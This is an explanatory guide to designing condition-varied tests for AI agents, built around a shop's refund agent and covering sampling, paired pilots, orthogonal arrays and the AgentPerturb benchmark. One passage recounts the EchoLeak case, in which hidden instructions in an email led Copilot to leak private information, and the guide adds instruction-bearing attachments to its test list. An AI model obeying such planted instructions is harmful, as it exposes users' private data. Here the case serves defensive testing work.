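Engineers who build self-driving cars use the term "operational design domain" for the declared range of conditions in which a system must work. It includes limits on weather, geography and time of day, and specifies which road features must be present or absent. Engineers often describe it with an ontology, a structured inventory of the things that can occur, their properties and the relations among them.

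Khlaaf applies the idea to AI systems in general. Her inventory has five categories: the application, the people involved, the component or interface through which harm can arise, legally protected characteristics such as age and disability, and assets such as data and money. The assessor has to consider every category, even one that seems to carry no risk. In the refund case, the evaluator might notice under "people involved" that the person asking isn't always the person who paid, and under "protected characteristics" that some customers write in another language or use a screen reader. But Khlaaf built the inventory to find harms, so it is less helpful for finding ordinary causes of failure, such as a discount that complicates the calculation.

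The domain should also cover what the agent is allowed to do. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) gives the example of a robot that can physically get through a crowded hospital corridor but is not allowed to use it at certain hours. Similarly, the refund agent may be able to send $900 even though the shop's rules reserve that decision for a clerk. The evaluator should also list conditions like these that fall just outside the domain, because customers will make such requests and the agent will have to hand the case over.

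An inventory written for people may not suit a program that generates tests. The University of York's *Situation hyperspace* (2020) describes how researchers studied existing inventories for self-driving cars and concluded that they needed a different structure, one their test generator could search. For the shop, a plain table of variables and levels is enough.

### Adding probabilities

A tree of categories shows which conditions can occur, but not how often or in what combinations, so tests drawn from it can have the wrong mix, as the even and easy refund tests did. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes storing the frequencies in the inventory.

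The modeller begins with the ordinary tree and divides each property into classes. She then enters how often each class occurs, ignoring all connections. For the refund agent, she might enter that 20% of requests concern orders that have not arrived and 40% report damage (invented figures, like the others for the shop).

Next she enters the logical constraints. In Wiesbrock's railway example, it cannot snow when the weather is warm. In the shop, an order that has not arrived cannot have arrived damaged, yet if a program drew the two properties independently, $0.20 \times 0.40 = 8\%$ of its test conversations would contain that impossible pair. The modeller sets the pair to zero and keeps the overall frequencies, which determines the other cells:

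| | Damage reported | Other reason | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not arrived | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| Arrived | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| **Total** | **40%** | **60%** | **100%** |

Many connections are looser than this. Temperature tends to rise towards midday, but not by a fixed amount. Here the modeller writes down a function $F$, where $F(x)$ is the value of $y$ that typically goes with $x$. An algorithm then looks for the joint distribution $\hat p$ that solves

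$$\min_{\hat p} \sum_{x,y} \operatorname{dist}\bigl(y, F(x)\bigr)\,\hat p(x,y)$$

among all distributions that keep the stated frequencies of $x$ and of $y$. In words, it puts as much probability as it can on pairs that fit the function, without changing how common each value is. A noise setting loosens the connection.

Suppose 10% of refund conversations take place on sale days and 5% run into a payment time-out. If the two were unrelated, 0.5% of conversations would have both. The highest possible share is 5%, which occurs when every time-out falls on a sale day, so that half of all sale-day conversations run into a time-out. A test of 1,000 conversations would include 5 such cases at the lower share and 50 at the higher. The noise setting gives values in between.

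Finally, a program turns all this into a Bayesian network, a graph that links each variable to those it depends on and gives its probabilities for every combination of their values. The program draws abstract cases from the network, such as "sale day, time-out, order arrived, damage reported", and fills in a particular order and amount. People have long built these networks by hand, but the tables of conditional probabilities become unmanageable in a large model. In Wiesbrock's method, the modeller enters only the overall frequencies and the rough shape of each connection, and the program recalculates the tables whenever she splits or merges a class.

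The sampled tests occur in realistic proportions, unlike tests picked from a plain tree. If the system has to tell cats from dogs, for example, a tester who picks combinations from the tree alone will use about as many short-nosed cats as long-nosed ones, however common each type really is. Ideally the modeller would keep subdividing the classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case in a class. Wiesbrock concedes that nobody can do this systematically with realistic resources, and advises making the model as detailed as is practical.

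The evidence for the method is still thin. Wiesbrock reports earlier experiments in which even rough frequencies worked better than choosing combinations, but the worked example is a simplified railway simulation, and the method has not yet been fully compared with conventional ones. A shop with a new chat window also has no frequency tables like the snowfall records that railway engineers can look up. The network cannot contain loops, which is awkward for conversations, because a customer's impatience affects the agent's replies and the replies affect the customer's patience. Most importantly, the program can only sample what is in the tree, so if gift recipients are missing from it, none will appear in the test, however good the statistics are.

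### A walk through the interaction loop

Another way to find candidates is to follow the agent through one cycle of its work and ask at each step what could differ between the test and real use. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents*, take the cycle from the Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of an agent that observes, acts, changes its environment and receives a reward. Roboticists have long used this model to study why a robot that works in simulation fails in the real world, and Liu and colleagues complain that people who build language-model agents are rediscovering the same problems.

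*Observation* covers everything the agent reads. Customers make typing errors, paste in irrelevant text and write in languages the tests did not include. Liu and colleagues describe agents that understand a request in Chinese and choose the right tool, but fill in its fields in Chinese when the tool accepts only English. In the study they cite, this mistake roughly doubled GPT-5's error rate.

At the *action* step, the evaluator looks at the available tools, especially those an agent could confuse. The *transition* is what happens after a tool call. The call may time out, fail halfway or return incomplete data. *Reward* concerns what counts as success. Liu and colleagues note that agents often aim only for the right answer, although time and money also matter in real use. For example, a correct refund may be worth little to the shop if the customer left ten minutes earlier.

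*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) supplies ready-made levels for these steps. It lists 22 conditions and traces each to a published study or to a bug report about real agent software. In one report, a customer's typing error got into a tool's name and crashed the program. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the software froze. The paper distinguishes six levels for a failed call: a time-out, a rate limit, a rejected login, a server error, a garbled reply and a parameter that the tool no longer accepts.

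According to another report, LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, by default set no limit on how long to wait for a reply, so an agent could hang forever. That default is part of the scaffold, so the condition to list is a slow reply, which exposes it.

The loop applies to any agent that uses tools, so it makes technical faults easy to find but has little to do with refunds. None of the 22 conditions involves a person who received the kettle as a present. Zhou and colleagues also test only single requests, so their list doesn't include customers who change their minds halfway through.

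### Task demands, records and colleagues

To find conditions specific to refunds, the evaluator can ask what a correct solution requires and what would make each part harder. Burden and colleagues did something similar when they labelled their arena tasks by distance and obstacles. Refunding a cracked kettle takes one lookup. If the customer is returning two of three items from a discounted set, the agent has to work out their share of the price, and if there is a 30-day limit, it also has to compare dates. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adds other conditions, such as ambiguous requests, tight limits on time or computing, and conflicting instructions. The evaluator may still overlook demands that are trivial for people.

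Logs of real conversations are the best source for how often each condition occurs. The shop can use them to count how many customers leave out the order number, or to see that people attach photographs. But a log contains only what reached the agent, so it omits customers who saw the chat window and telephoned instead. It may also cover only a short period. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic keeps inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and that some business customers arrange for it to keep none. A 30-day log read in March would include no conversations from Christmas. Ezell and colleagues also recommend recording the state of each tool, such as the contents of a shopping cart before and after the agent used it, because the conversation alone may not show this.

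Incident reports describe conditions that have already caused harm. In the EchoLeak case, which Ezell and colleagues analyse, researchers found that hidden instructions in an email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant give away private information. The refund agent also reads material from strangers, so the evaluator should include hidden instructions in a customer's attachment in the list of conditions.

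Public collections of incidents usually lack the detail needed to identify the conditions behind an incident. Two of the best known take their cases from news articles and have no activity logs. Ezell and colleagues repeat an example of two accidents with the same self-driving vehicle, one involving unexpected braking and the other a misidentified stop sign. A coarse classification could record both as collisions with similar injuries and omit the condition the tester needs. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) describes the analysis of AI incidents as nascent and warns that collecting reports does not by itself reduce risk. It mentions work in which language models infer possible causes from reports. Testers can add these causes to the list of candidates without confirming them first, since the test will check whether they matter. However, no collection of incidents shows how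 often a condition occurs without causing an incident.

People who already do the job know about conditions that the documentation omits. A refund clerk, for example, will mention gift recipients and parcels that arrive in two parts. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (2026) proposes a method in which such experts design an agent together with its developers. Its questions about tools would also help a tester, such as what should happen when a request is ambiguous, a call has to be repeated or only part of a result comes back. Wiesbrock advises showing future users simple simulations of sampled cases, so a clerk could notice that none of them includes a lost receipt. Clerks will still leave out whatever they handle without thinking, and they won't know about conditions that only an agent faces, such as two tools with the same name.

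### What affects the agent without its knowledge

Some conditions change the outcome but never appear in anything the agent reads. Israelsen and colleagues include them in Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, their framework for agents that assess their own competence. It separates the variables an agent uses to solve its task from a "catch all" set of other changing variables that affect how well it does. In their doughnut truck example, the planner uses only the positions of the truck and a motorcycle gang. The catch-all set includes traffic, humidity and the state of the onboard processor.

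A variable can be in the remainder even if the designers thought about it. They may have considered the heat, assumed that the processor would stay cool, and given the planner no temperature reading. The evaluator should still list temperature, because the truck's success depends on that assumption and the planner has no way to detect when it is wrong.

A language-model agent has no fixed set of variables, so the nearest equivalent is the text it receives from the conversation, the policy and its tools. For the refund agent, "everything else" might include a clerk refunding the same order at the same moment, or a bank that has already returned the customer's money. The agent's log will not show either of these, so the evaluator has to ask the payments team or compare the log with the payment service's records. Someone still has to think of these conditions, because "everything else" does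 not list them.

### Why designers and testers overlook the same things

The courier robot that mistook snow for grass shows why a careful tester can miss what the designers missed. Suppose its software distinguishes dry, wet and icy weather. A tester who takes her list of conditions from the software will test all three and never try the robot in snow. The written requirements would not help her, because they don't mention snow either. Alexander and colleagues observe that testers may hold the same false assumptions as programmers, so their tests miss the faults those assumptions caused. They also cite a suggestion by Dogramadzi and colleagues that most of the difficult situations a robot encounters have less to do with its mission than with operating in the world at all, which makes them easy to forget.

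Some engineers hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately and choosing the output by vote. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). According to *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), the programs in that experiment failed together significantly more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Programmers who share training or reference materials tend to misread a specification in the same way, and an omission in the specification affects all of them.

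The same arithmetic applies to lists of conditions. Suppose a designer overlooks a fifth of the conditions that matter. If a tester also overlooks a fifth, independently, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. But if the tester overlooks 60% of the conditions that the designer missed, together they miss $0.2 \times 0.6 = 12\%$. The second list still helps, but the two lists together miss three times as many conditions as independent lists would.

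The overlap should be smaller if the tester starts from the world instead of the software. She first asks what weather the city has, then what the robot does about it. Alexander and colleagues recommend defining the range of possible situations first and generating tests from it. They think analysts are less likely to repeat the designers' assumptions when they write tests this indirectly. They had no experiment to support this, and an analyst who has never lived with snow could still leave it out. For the refund agent, this approach would mean having someone who has not read the agent's instructions list conditions from complaint letters and an afternoon with the clerks, and comparing the two lists only when both are finished.

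A language model can help draft the list, but evaluators should not rely on it alone. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) examined 14,320 software tests written by four language models and found that they favoured the "happy path", where everything goes as planned. The tests were especially weak on values outside the expected range and on code that handles errors, which are the areas where an evaluator wants help. If the same model also runs the agent, its list may reflect the agent's misunderstandings. Using a different model may not fix this. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) notes that earlier studies of code from language models had not examined whether separately generated programs fail independently.

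### The refund agent's list

Combining these sources, the shop's evaluator might arrive at the following list. The third column records whether the agent can see the condition.

| Variable | Levels | Visible to the agent? | Source of the entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order number | given; missing; wrong | Yes | Chat logs |
| Customer's language | English; Chinese; a mixture | Yes | Observation step, from Liu and colleagues |
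| Person asking | buyer; gift recipient; stranger with the buyer's details | Only what the person writes | Clerks, and the people category from Khlaaf |
| Order status | delivered; partly delivered; in transit | Yes | Operational design domain (returns policy) |
| Items to refund | one; two from a discounted set; items from several orders | Yes | Task demands |
| Amount | up to $200; more than $200 | Yes | Operational design domain (what the agent may do) |
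| Original payment method | valid card; closed card; gift card | Partly, until it tries the refund | Payment records |
| Payment service | works; refuses with a clear error; rate limit; times out with the outcome unknown | Only the reply | Transition step, from Zhou and colleagues |
| Refund tools | one; two with the same name | Yes | Action step, from Zhou and colleagues |
| Customer's attachment | ordinary photo; photo containing instructions to the agent | Yes | Incident report, from Ezell and colleagues |
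| Other action on the order | none; clerk is refunding it; bank has returned the money | No | Payments team, prompted by the remainder in Israelsen and colleagues |
| Customer's patience | waits; leaves after two minutes | Not until the customer leaves | Reward step, from Liu and colleagues |
| Day | ordinary; sale | Not unless someone tells it | Chat logs and the sales calendar |

The shop's claim doesn't cover a few of the levels. For example, when the amount is over $200, the agent succeeds by passing the case to a clerk. The evaluator therefore has to list each of these levels with its correct outcome. She should also note which variables tend to occur together, such as sale days and time-outs.

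Some rows will look odd to the agent's developers. They may reply that the shop has only one refund tool, and the evaluator can then record that as a reason to hold the variable fixed. She can't test every combination anyway, because the table allows 279,936 of them even with so few levels.

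## Choosing which conditions to vary and in which combinations

The refund agent's list has 13 variables, too many for the shop to vary them all. A variable is worth varying if it probably affects the agent's success and if the mix of its values in real use is unknown or differs from the mix in the test. These two requirements correspond to the two factors in the omitted-variable formula.

A missing order number is clearly worth varying. Two refund tools with the same name might confuse the agent, but the shop has only one refund tool, both in the test and in use, so the evaluator can hold that fixed. Sale days probably affect the agent only through other variables, such as time-outs and large orders, so she can leave out the day if she varies those directly.

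The evaluator can also use the formula to decide which effects are small enough to ignore. Suppose the share of customers who write in Chinese is within 20 percentage points of the share in the test, and writing in Chinese lowers the agent's success rate by 10 points. Leaving language out then shifts the overall success rate by at most 2 points. But the formula only covers the success rate, and some rare failures are serious. Strangers who have the buyer's details may be too rare to affect the rate, but paying one of them is much worse than an ordinary failure, so she should include them when she looks for failures.

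### Screening the list with paired tests

When the evaluator can't guess whether a variable matters, she can run a small pilot. She runs paired tests on 20 ordinary refund tasks, moving only that variable to its hardest level, and counts the tasks whose result changed. If the variable has no effect, a change from success to failure is as likely as the reverse. The probability that all the changes go the same way is then $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 0.0625$ for five changes and 0.031 for six, so she needs at least six changes to meet the usual 5% standard, even when all of them go the same way.

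*Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) made this calculation for methods that have a model reconsider doubtful answers. The study used 60 tasks from each of two benchmarks, so six changes on either benchmark amounted to 10 percentage points. A method that truly improved 5% of the tasks would have met the standard only 7.9% of the time. Detecting that improvement four times out of five would have required 157 tasks.

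Smaller pilots miss even larger effects. The table is based on the assumption that a condition makes the agent fail some tasks it would otherwise pass and leaves all other results unchanged.

| Pairs in the pilot | Chance of seeing no change if the condition breaks 10% of tasks | Highest share of broken tasks still plausible after seeing none | Observed loss needed for the 5% standard |
|---|---|---|---|
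| 10 | 35% | 26% | 60 points |
| 20 | 12% | 14% | 30 points |
| 30 | 4% | 10% | 20 points |
| 60 | 0.2% | 5% | 10 points |

The third column uses Sethi's formula for an upper limit at 95% confidence, $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ for $n$ pairs. An evaluator who sees no change in ten pairs may conclude that the variable is harmless, although it could still break a quarter of the tasks.

Real pilots are noisier than this, because an agent's results can change even when the situation doesn't. If an agent passes a task 80% of the time, two identical runs give different results with probability $2 \times 0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.32$. In 20 such pairs, about three tasks would get worse and three would get better by luck alone. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on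 the run. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, to zero did not remove the variation. The evaluator can measure this variation by running the ordinary condition twice.

Comparisons between agents have the same problem. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six combinations of agent and model 52 times. When they compared combinations on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that telling the agents apart reliably would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each. One test in *CogArena* (2026), which puts agents through psychological experiments, has only six trials but needs about 50 to detect the preference it looks for.

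Pairing can detect smaller differences with the same number of tasks, because a task's difficulty affects both runs and cancels out. *OpenGameEval* (2026) has 84 tasks in which agents program computer games. For a typical pair of models, the smallest difference it can detect is 9.2 points when the models are compared task by task, and 18.3 points when only their overall scores are compared. Even with pairing, detecting small effects takes many runs. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) describes a planned experiment with 288 paired starting points and three repetitions of each condition, which is expected to detect only differences of at least about 8 to 10 points. The paper corrects an earlier draft's figure of 4 to 5 points, which did not follow from its own formula.

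Sethi also recommends two checks that take almost no effort. The first is to count the tasks on which a change is possible. The methods in Sethi's study could only help where the model's first answer was wrong, and in one set of 60 answers only four were. The test required at least six changes, so even a perfect method would have failed it. In a screening pilot, a hazard can only break a task that the agent would otherwise pass. If the refund agent passes only five of 20 tasks under ordinary conditions, a hazard can make it fail at most five more, fewer than the six needed.

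The evaluator should also check whether the condition took effect. Three of Sethi's methods replaced no answers on the 60 arithmetic problems, so the comparison couldn't show whether replacing answers helps. Similarly, a payment time-out can't affect a conversation in which the agent never reaches the payment step. The evaluator should count how often the agent encountered the time-out as well as how often she scheduled it.

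She should decide before the pilot what result will remove a variable from the list. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a study of how the user's language affects agents. The researchers set such a rule in advance. In a pilot for a second subject area, an agent from another vendor showed none of the failures under study in 120 episodes, so they dropped it. If the episodes were independent, this puts its failure rate below about 2.5%. Dropping the agent halved that experiment, but left open whether the findings hold for another vendor's model.

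Dropping a variable that matters usually does more harm than keeping one that doesn't, so the rule for keeping variables should be lenient. The evaluator might keep a variable if the tasks that got worse in the pilot outnumbered those that got better by three or more, and run more pairs if the margin was one or two. A pilot this small is only good for deciding what to test next, so the evaluator shouldn't report its results as findings about the agent.

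### Sampling to suit the aim

Once the evaluator has chosen the variables, she has to decide how often each level should occur. The answer depends on her aim.

The psychologist Egon Brunswik first argued for sampling situations as they occur in use. Psychologists carefully chose representative people for their experiments, but they built situations for convenience, usually varying one or two things and holding the rest constant. Brunswik called this systematic design. He wanted representative design instead, with situations sampled from the environment to which the conclusion would apply. *Psychology and the Representative Design of Experiments* (Brunswik, 1956) treats choosing the variables and deciding how to vary them as separate parts of designing an experiment.

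In 1944 Brunswik tried the idea on perception. As Hoffrage and Hertwig recount, someone interrupted a graduate student at intervals during her ordinary day, on the street, on campus and at home, and asked what stood out most to her at that moment. Brunswik conceded that the sample might not represent life perfectly, but he thought it was more representative and varied than any laboratory design could be.

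An essay published by the Brunswik Society (2022) reports a common objection that nobody can really sample situations, or at least not easily. A shop with a chat window has much less trouble with this than Brunswik did, because it can draw old conversations at random from its logs. The objection still applies to a service that hasn't opened yet, and to customers who never reach the chat window. In *Thoughts Provoked by Bernard Wolf's Paper*, Hammond (2005) recalls that a student said in 1950 that experimenters ought to sample variables as well as objects, and that Brunswik agreed enthusiastically. By that standard, the evaluator's list of variables is a non-random sample of those that could matter.

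An evaluator who wants to find failures should choose hard cases instead. *Evaluating More with Less* (Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much the two aims conflict. It compared 14 ways of choosing a small part of a benchmark, using published results for ten benchmarks with 12 to 101 agents each. It measured how well each selection estimated an agent's success rate on the whole benchmark and how many failures it found.

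Category partition was the best method overall for estimating success. It sorts tasks into categories by visible features, such as task type and description length, and then takes one task from each category in turn. When the researchers could use a fifth of the tasks, it had the lowest typical error on five of the ten benchmarks. For finding failures, it was usually better to have a language model rate every task's difficulty beforehand and then pick those rated hardest.

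GPT-5.2 Codex's results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repairs, show the conflict between finding failures and estimating the success rate. The agent failed 136 of the 500 tasks, a success rate of 72.8%. It failed 53 of the 100 tasks that the language model rated hardest, nearly twice the 27 or so expected from a random choice. But treating those 100 tasks as a fair sample would put its success rate at 47%, almost 26 points too low. Category partition estimated the rate to within 0.8 points and cut the cost of the test from $225 to $47. The hard tasks also cost more to run, about $80 for a typical agent.

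Category partition gives small categories too much weight. It divides SWE-bench Verified into 89 categories, so in a sample of 100 tasks, the first pass takes one task from each category and leaves only 11 places. The five largest categories hold 35.4% of the benchmark but can get at most ten places. The method estimates the overall rate well only if this imbalance happens to matter little. On SWE-bench Verified, its typical error rose from 1.8 to 2.8 points when the sample grew from 100 to 250 tasks, while the error of random samples fell from 3.3 to 1.6. On a set of programming contest problems, at the smaller sample size, its error was 13.8 points, compared with 4.2 for random samples.

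Weighting each category by its size would correct the imbalance. A random sample is still a good default, and it estimated success significantly better than every method that picked tasks by difficulty. Asgari and colleagues measured how well a sample reproduces the score on the whole benchmark, not the success rate in any particular shop.

A tester can split her budget between a random sample to estimate the success rate and a set of hard cases to find failures, as long as she reports the two scores separately. To find out which conditions cause failures, she needs a third kind of sample, in which each level of one variable appears equally often with each level of the others.

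### Fewer runs than combinations

The simplest balanced test runs every combination the same number of times, but the number of runs needed grows quickly as variables are added. Four variables with three levels each make $3^4 = 81$ combinations. *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026) crosses six variables with two or three levels each, which makes 144 combinations, and runs each only once.

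Changing one variable at a time requires far fewer tests than trying every combination, but *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) points out that testing two components separately won't reveal whether they help an agent only when it has both.

An orthogonal array lies between these extremes. It is a table of test situations in which, for any two variables, every pair of levels occurs equally often. *Design-Driven Inference for Online Experiments* (2026) gives the formal definition for two levels, and calls such an array one of strength two because the balance holds for every two columns. Four variables with three levels each need only nine situations. For the refund agent, they could be these:

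| Situation | Order number | Language | Items to refund | Original payment method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | given | English | one | valid card |
| 2 | given | Chinese | discounted set | closed card |
| 3 | given | mixture | several orders | gift card |
| 4 | missing | English | discounted set | gift card |
| 5 | missing | Chinese | several orders | valid card |
| 6 | missing | mixture | one | closed card |
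| 7 | wrong | English | several orders | closed card |
| 8 | wrong | Chinese | one | gift card |
| 9 | wrong | mixture | discounted set | valid card |

The four variables form six pairs, and each pair has nine combinations of levels, making 54 combinations in all. Each situation contains six of these, one for each pair, so nine situations can cover all 54 only if none is repeated. The table includes each one once.

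To estimate the effect of a missing order number, the evaluator compares the average success in situations 4 to 6 with the average in situations 1 to 3. Each group contains every language, every kind of item and every payment method once. If these variables have the same effect whether or not the order number is missing, their effects cancel in the comparison. She should run each situation many times, because the results of a single conversation in each would mostly reflect luck.

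If she only wants to find failures, every pair of levels has to occur at least once, but the pairs don't have to occur equally often. A table that meets this weaker requirement is called a covering array, and it can be very small. Serra, Guan and colleagues (2026) show in *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* that six tests are enough for ten on-off variables, which have 1,024 combinations. One test switches all ten on. Each variable is also on in two of the other five tests, with a different two for each variable, which is possible because there are exactly ten ways to choose two tests from five. Any two variables are both on in the first test. Because their other two tests are not the same, each is on in at least one test where the other is off. Together they are on in at most four of the five tests, so both are off in at least one.

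Evidence from ordinary software suggests that covering every pair of conditions is a sensible start. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (Qin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of fault reports from several projects, in which Kuhn and colleagues found that testing all pairs could reveal over 70% of the faults, and testing all triples about 90%. Agents may not fail in the same pattern. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this kind of testing assumes most failures involve only a few variables. It adds that covering the combinations doesn't tell the tester how the variables interact.

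A conventional program usually fails every time the combination that triggers a fault occurs, but an agent may fail only some of the time. If a closed card and a missing order number together lower the agent's success rate to 50%, a single test conversation has a 50% chance of missing the problem. With five repetitions, the chance that all of them succeed falls to about 3%.

Some combinations are also impossible or pointless. In an example from Qin and colleagues, a compatibility rule excludes two of 36 combinations, and nine tests still cover all the permitted pairs. Serra and colleagues explain that, in general, forbidden pairs turn an easy design problem into a computationally hard one.

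The refund table should leave out strangers who pose as the buyer. The agent should turn them away before it looks at the payment method, so a conversation with a stranger and a closed card wouldn't test the two together. The evaluator should test strangers separately.

### How a reduced design can blame the wrong variable

With so few runs, the effect of one variable can be impossible to distinguish from the combined effect of two others. For example, a test might vary whether the payment service times out ($A$), whether the customer leaves out the order number ($B$) and whether she writes in Chinese ($C$). Each variable is $+1$ when the adverse condition is present and $-1$ when it is not. Suppose that after a time-out the agent needs the order number to check whether the money moved. Its success rate is 0.5 when the service times out and the number is missing, and 0.9 otherwise, regardless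 of language.

The three variables have eight combinations in total. To save money, the evaluator runs only the four in which $C = A \times B$. These four are balanced, since for any two variables, each pair of levels occurs once.

| Time-out ($A$) | No order number ($B$) | Chinese ($C$) | Success rate | In the four-run test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | yes | 0.9 | yes |
| yes | no | no | 0.9 | yes |
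| no | yes | no | 0.9 | yes |
| yes | yes | yes | 0.5 | yes |
| no | no | no | 0.9 | no |
| yes | no | yes | 0.9 | no |
| no | yes | yes | 0.9 | no |
| yes | yes | no | 0.5 | no |

In the four-run test, the agent's average success is $(0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7$ with customers who write in Chinese and 0.9 with the others. Writing in Chinese appears to lower success by 0.2, so the shop might pay for a translation service it doesn't need. With all eight runs, both averages are 0.8.

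The four-run test can't separate $C$ from the interaction between $A$ and $B$, because the two have the same pattern of plus and minus signs. Writing $e$ for an effect, the evaluator's estimate is

$$\hat e_C = e_C + e_{AB} = 0 + (-0.2).$$

Here $e_{AB}$ is half the difference between the effect of a time-out without an order number ($-0.4$) and its effect with one (0). This mixing of two effects is called confounding. Running the same four situations a thousand times would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the confounding.

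In this example the evaluator might notice that something is wrong. Time-outs and missing numbers also appear to reduce the success rate by 0.2 each. If the three losses added up, the success rate with no adverse condition would be $0.9 + 0.2 = 1.1$, which is impossible. If the success rates were lower, the evaluator would not get this warning.

She can correct the mistake by running the other four situations. $C$ appears to add 0.2 in those, so the two errors cancel. It would take less work to test the suspicious result directly, with paired conversations in English and Chinese under otherwise ordinary conditions. These would show no difference.

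The screening pilot would also miss this agent's failure, because neither a time-out nor a missing number does harm on its own, so the evaluator would drop both. She can guard against this by adding one version of each task that combines every compatible adverse level, as Lia and Dipta did in their benchmark. If the agent does much worse on that version than the separate results suggest, she should keep the variables that looked harmless and test them together.

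Testing a larger fraction of the possible combinations confounds fewer effects. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators* tests four on-off components of an agent with eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that the effect of a single component doesn't mix with the interaction of any two, though the interactions of two components still mix with one another. The researchers also ran the combination that should be best based on the single effects, which was not among the eight. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (2026) tests five on-off choices in building a small language model with 16 of the 32 combinations. This design separates all single effects and all interactions of two choices from each other, but each single effect still mixes with the interaction of the other four choices.

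When variables have different numbers of levels, a computer can search for a suitable subset of combinations. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) selects 242 of 30,720 combinations this way. Its statistical model has 232 quantities to estimate, so the design has only ten more runs than the minimum.

The nine-situation table for the refund agent is at the other extreme. Nine averages allow eight independent comparisons. Each of the four variables has three levels and uses two comparisons, so together they use all eight and leave none for interactions.

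One experiment that tested every combination gives mixed evidence on how often interactions matter. Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, switched five parts of an agent's scaffold on and off in all 32 combinations. These parts are features of the agent rather than its situation, but the same arithmetic applies to both. On questions that required looking up several facts, a formula that added the five separate effects explained about 92% of the variation between combinations. Adding interactions between pairs of parts made the formula's predictions for left-out combinations worse, partly because 32 results are few for estimating so many terms.

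Yet some parts that were harmful alone helped in certain combinations. Having the agent review its own steps lowered the score of a small model with tools from 0.284 to 0.212, but raised that of a larger one from 0.369 to 0.441. The separate effects may therefore predict most results well but be a poor guide to the best or worst combination. After a reduced test, the evaluator should run every combination of the two or three variables with the largest effects before acting on the result.

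### AgentPerturb, a design with twelve conditions

*AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, October 2026) uses a paired test that varies which of the agent's inputs is faulty and what is wrong with it. The faulty input can be the user's request, the written procedure, the context from earlier conversation, or the description of the tools. Each can have something missing, something irrelevant added, or something incorrect, which makes 12 conditions. In a coding task, for example, the test might remove an error message from the earlier conversation, or change "test before merge" in the procedure to "merge before test".

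The tasks were 25 from APEX-Agents, which covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and 25 from Toolathlon, whose tasks span several software applications. Ten models each did every task once in its original form and once under each condition, always with the same scaffold. This gave 300 altered runs per model on each benchmark.

A paired test of this kind is fair only if the altered task still has a solution. A language model wrote the alterations, and a second model checked that only the intended target had changed, that the goal and the correct answer were the same, that at least one way to succeed remained, and that the task still ran. The researchers rejected any alteration that failed a check and generated a new one. Where they removed a necessary fact, a simulated user supplied it if the agent asked.

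Every model did worse on the altered tasks. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on APEX-Agents and from 25.0 to 18.4 on Toolathlon. General ability was a poor predictor of the size of the loss. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Flash are one point apart on a general capability index, but on APEX-Agents Pro lost 4.4% of its original score and Flash lost 46.6%. Flash had the highest original score of all ten models, so an evaluator who looked only at the original tasks would have picked it. On Toolathlon the two lost almost the same share, 24.7% and 23.6%.

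The most damaging condition also differed between the benchmarks. Missing information in the user's request clearly did the most damage on Toolathlon, while several conditions did similar damage on APEX-Agents, with incorrect procedures slightly ahead. These comparisons average over the five models with complete results for each condition. A shop can't infer from either benchmark which condition will hurt its refund agent most.

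Twenty-five tasks are enough to show that such faults hurt agents on these benchmarks, since all ten models scored lower on both. They may also be enough to show the difference between the two DeepSeek models on APEX-Agents. The models are 33 points apart on the altered tasks, and even if that difference had a standard deviation of 40 points across tasks, its standard error would be only $40/\sqrt{25} = 8$ points. But the Flash figure fits poorly with another part of the paper. A loss of 41 points over 300 runs equals full credit on about 123 runs, while the researchers list only ten APEX-Agents runs in which Flash failed after succeeding on the original. Partial credit on APEX-Agents could explain some of the gap, but the 46.6% needs confirmation.

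Running 25 tasks shows very little about how a single condition affects a single model. Where results are pass or fail, as on Toolathlon, at least six tasks must change in the same direction, a difference of 24 points, for the test to detect an effect. If a condition broke 10% of tasks and changed nothing else, a test of this size would detect it about 3% of the time. The loss would have to be about 30 points for the test to detect it four times out of five.

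Low original scores make this problem worse. GLM-5.2 passed only four of the 25 original Toolathlon tasks (16%), so no condition could have turned six successes into failures. Xu and colleagues report that it lost 55.6% of its score, the largest relative loss on that benchmark. The loss would have been 41% with one fewer success on the original tasks, and about 65% with one more.

Finer comparisons use even fewer runs. Xu and colleagues found that rewriting a tool's description lowered the success rate of the model Hunyuan-3-High by 21.1 points, while adding a fake tool lowered it by only 4.3. The first figure is a net loss of four successes in 19 altered tasks, and the second is a net loss of one in 23. They suggest that a false description triggers no error message to warn the agent, which is plausible, but these results are too few to establish it.

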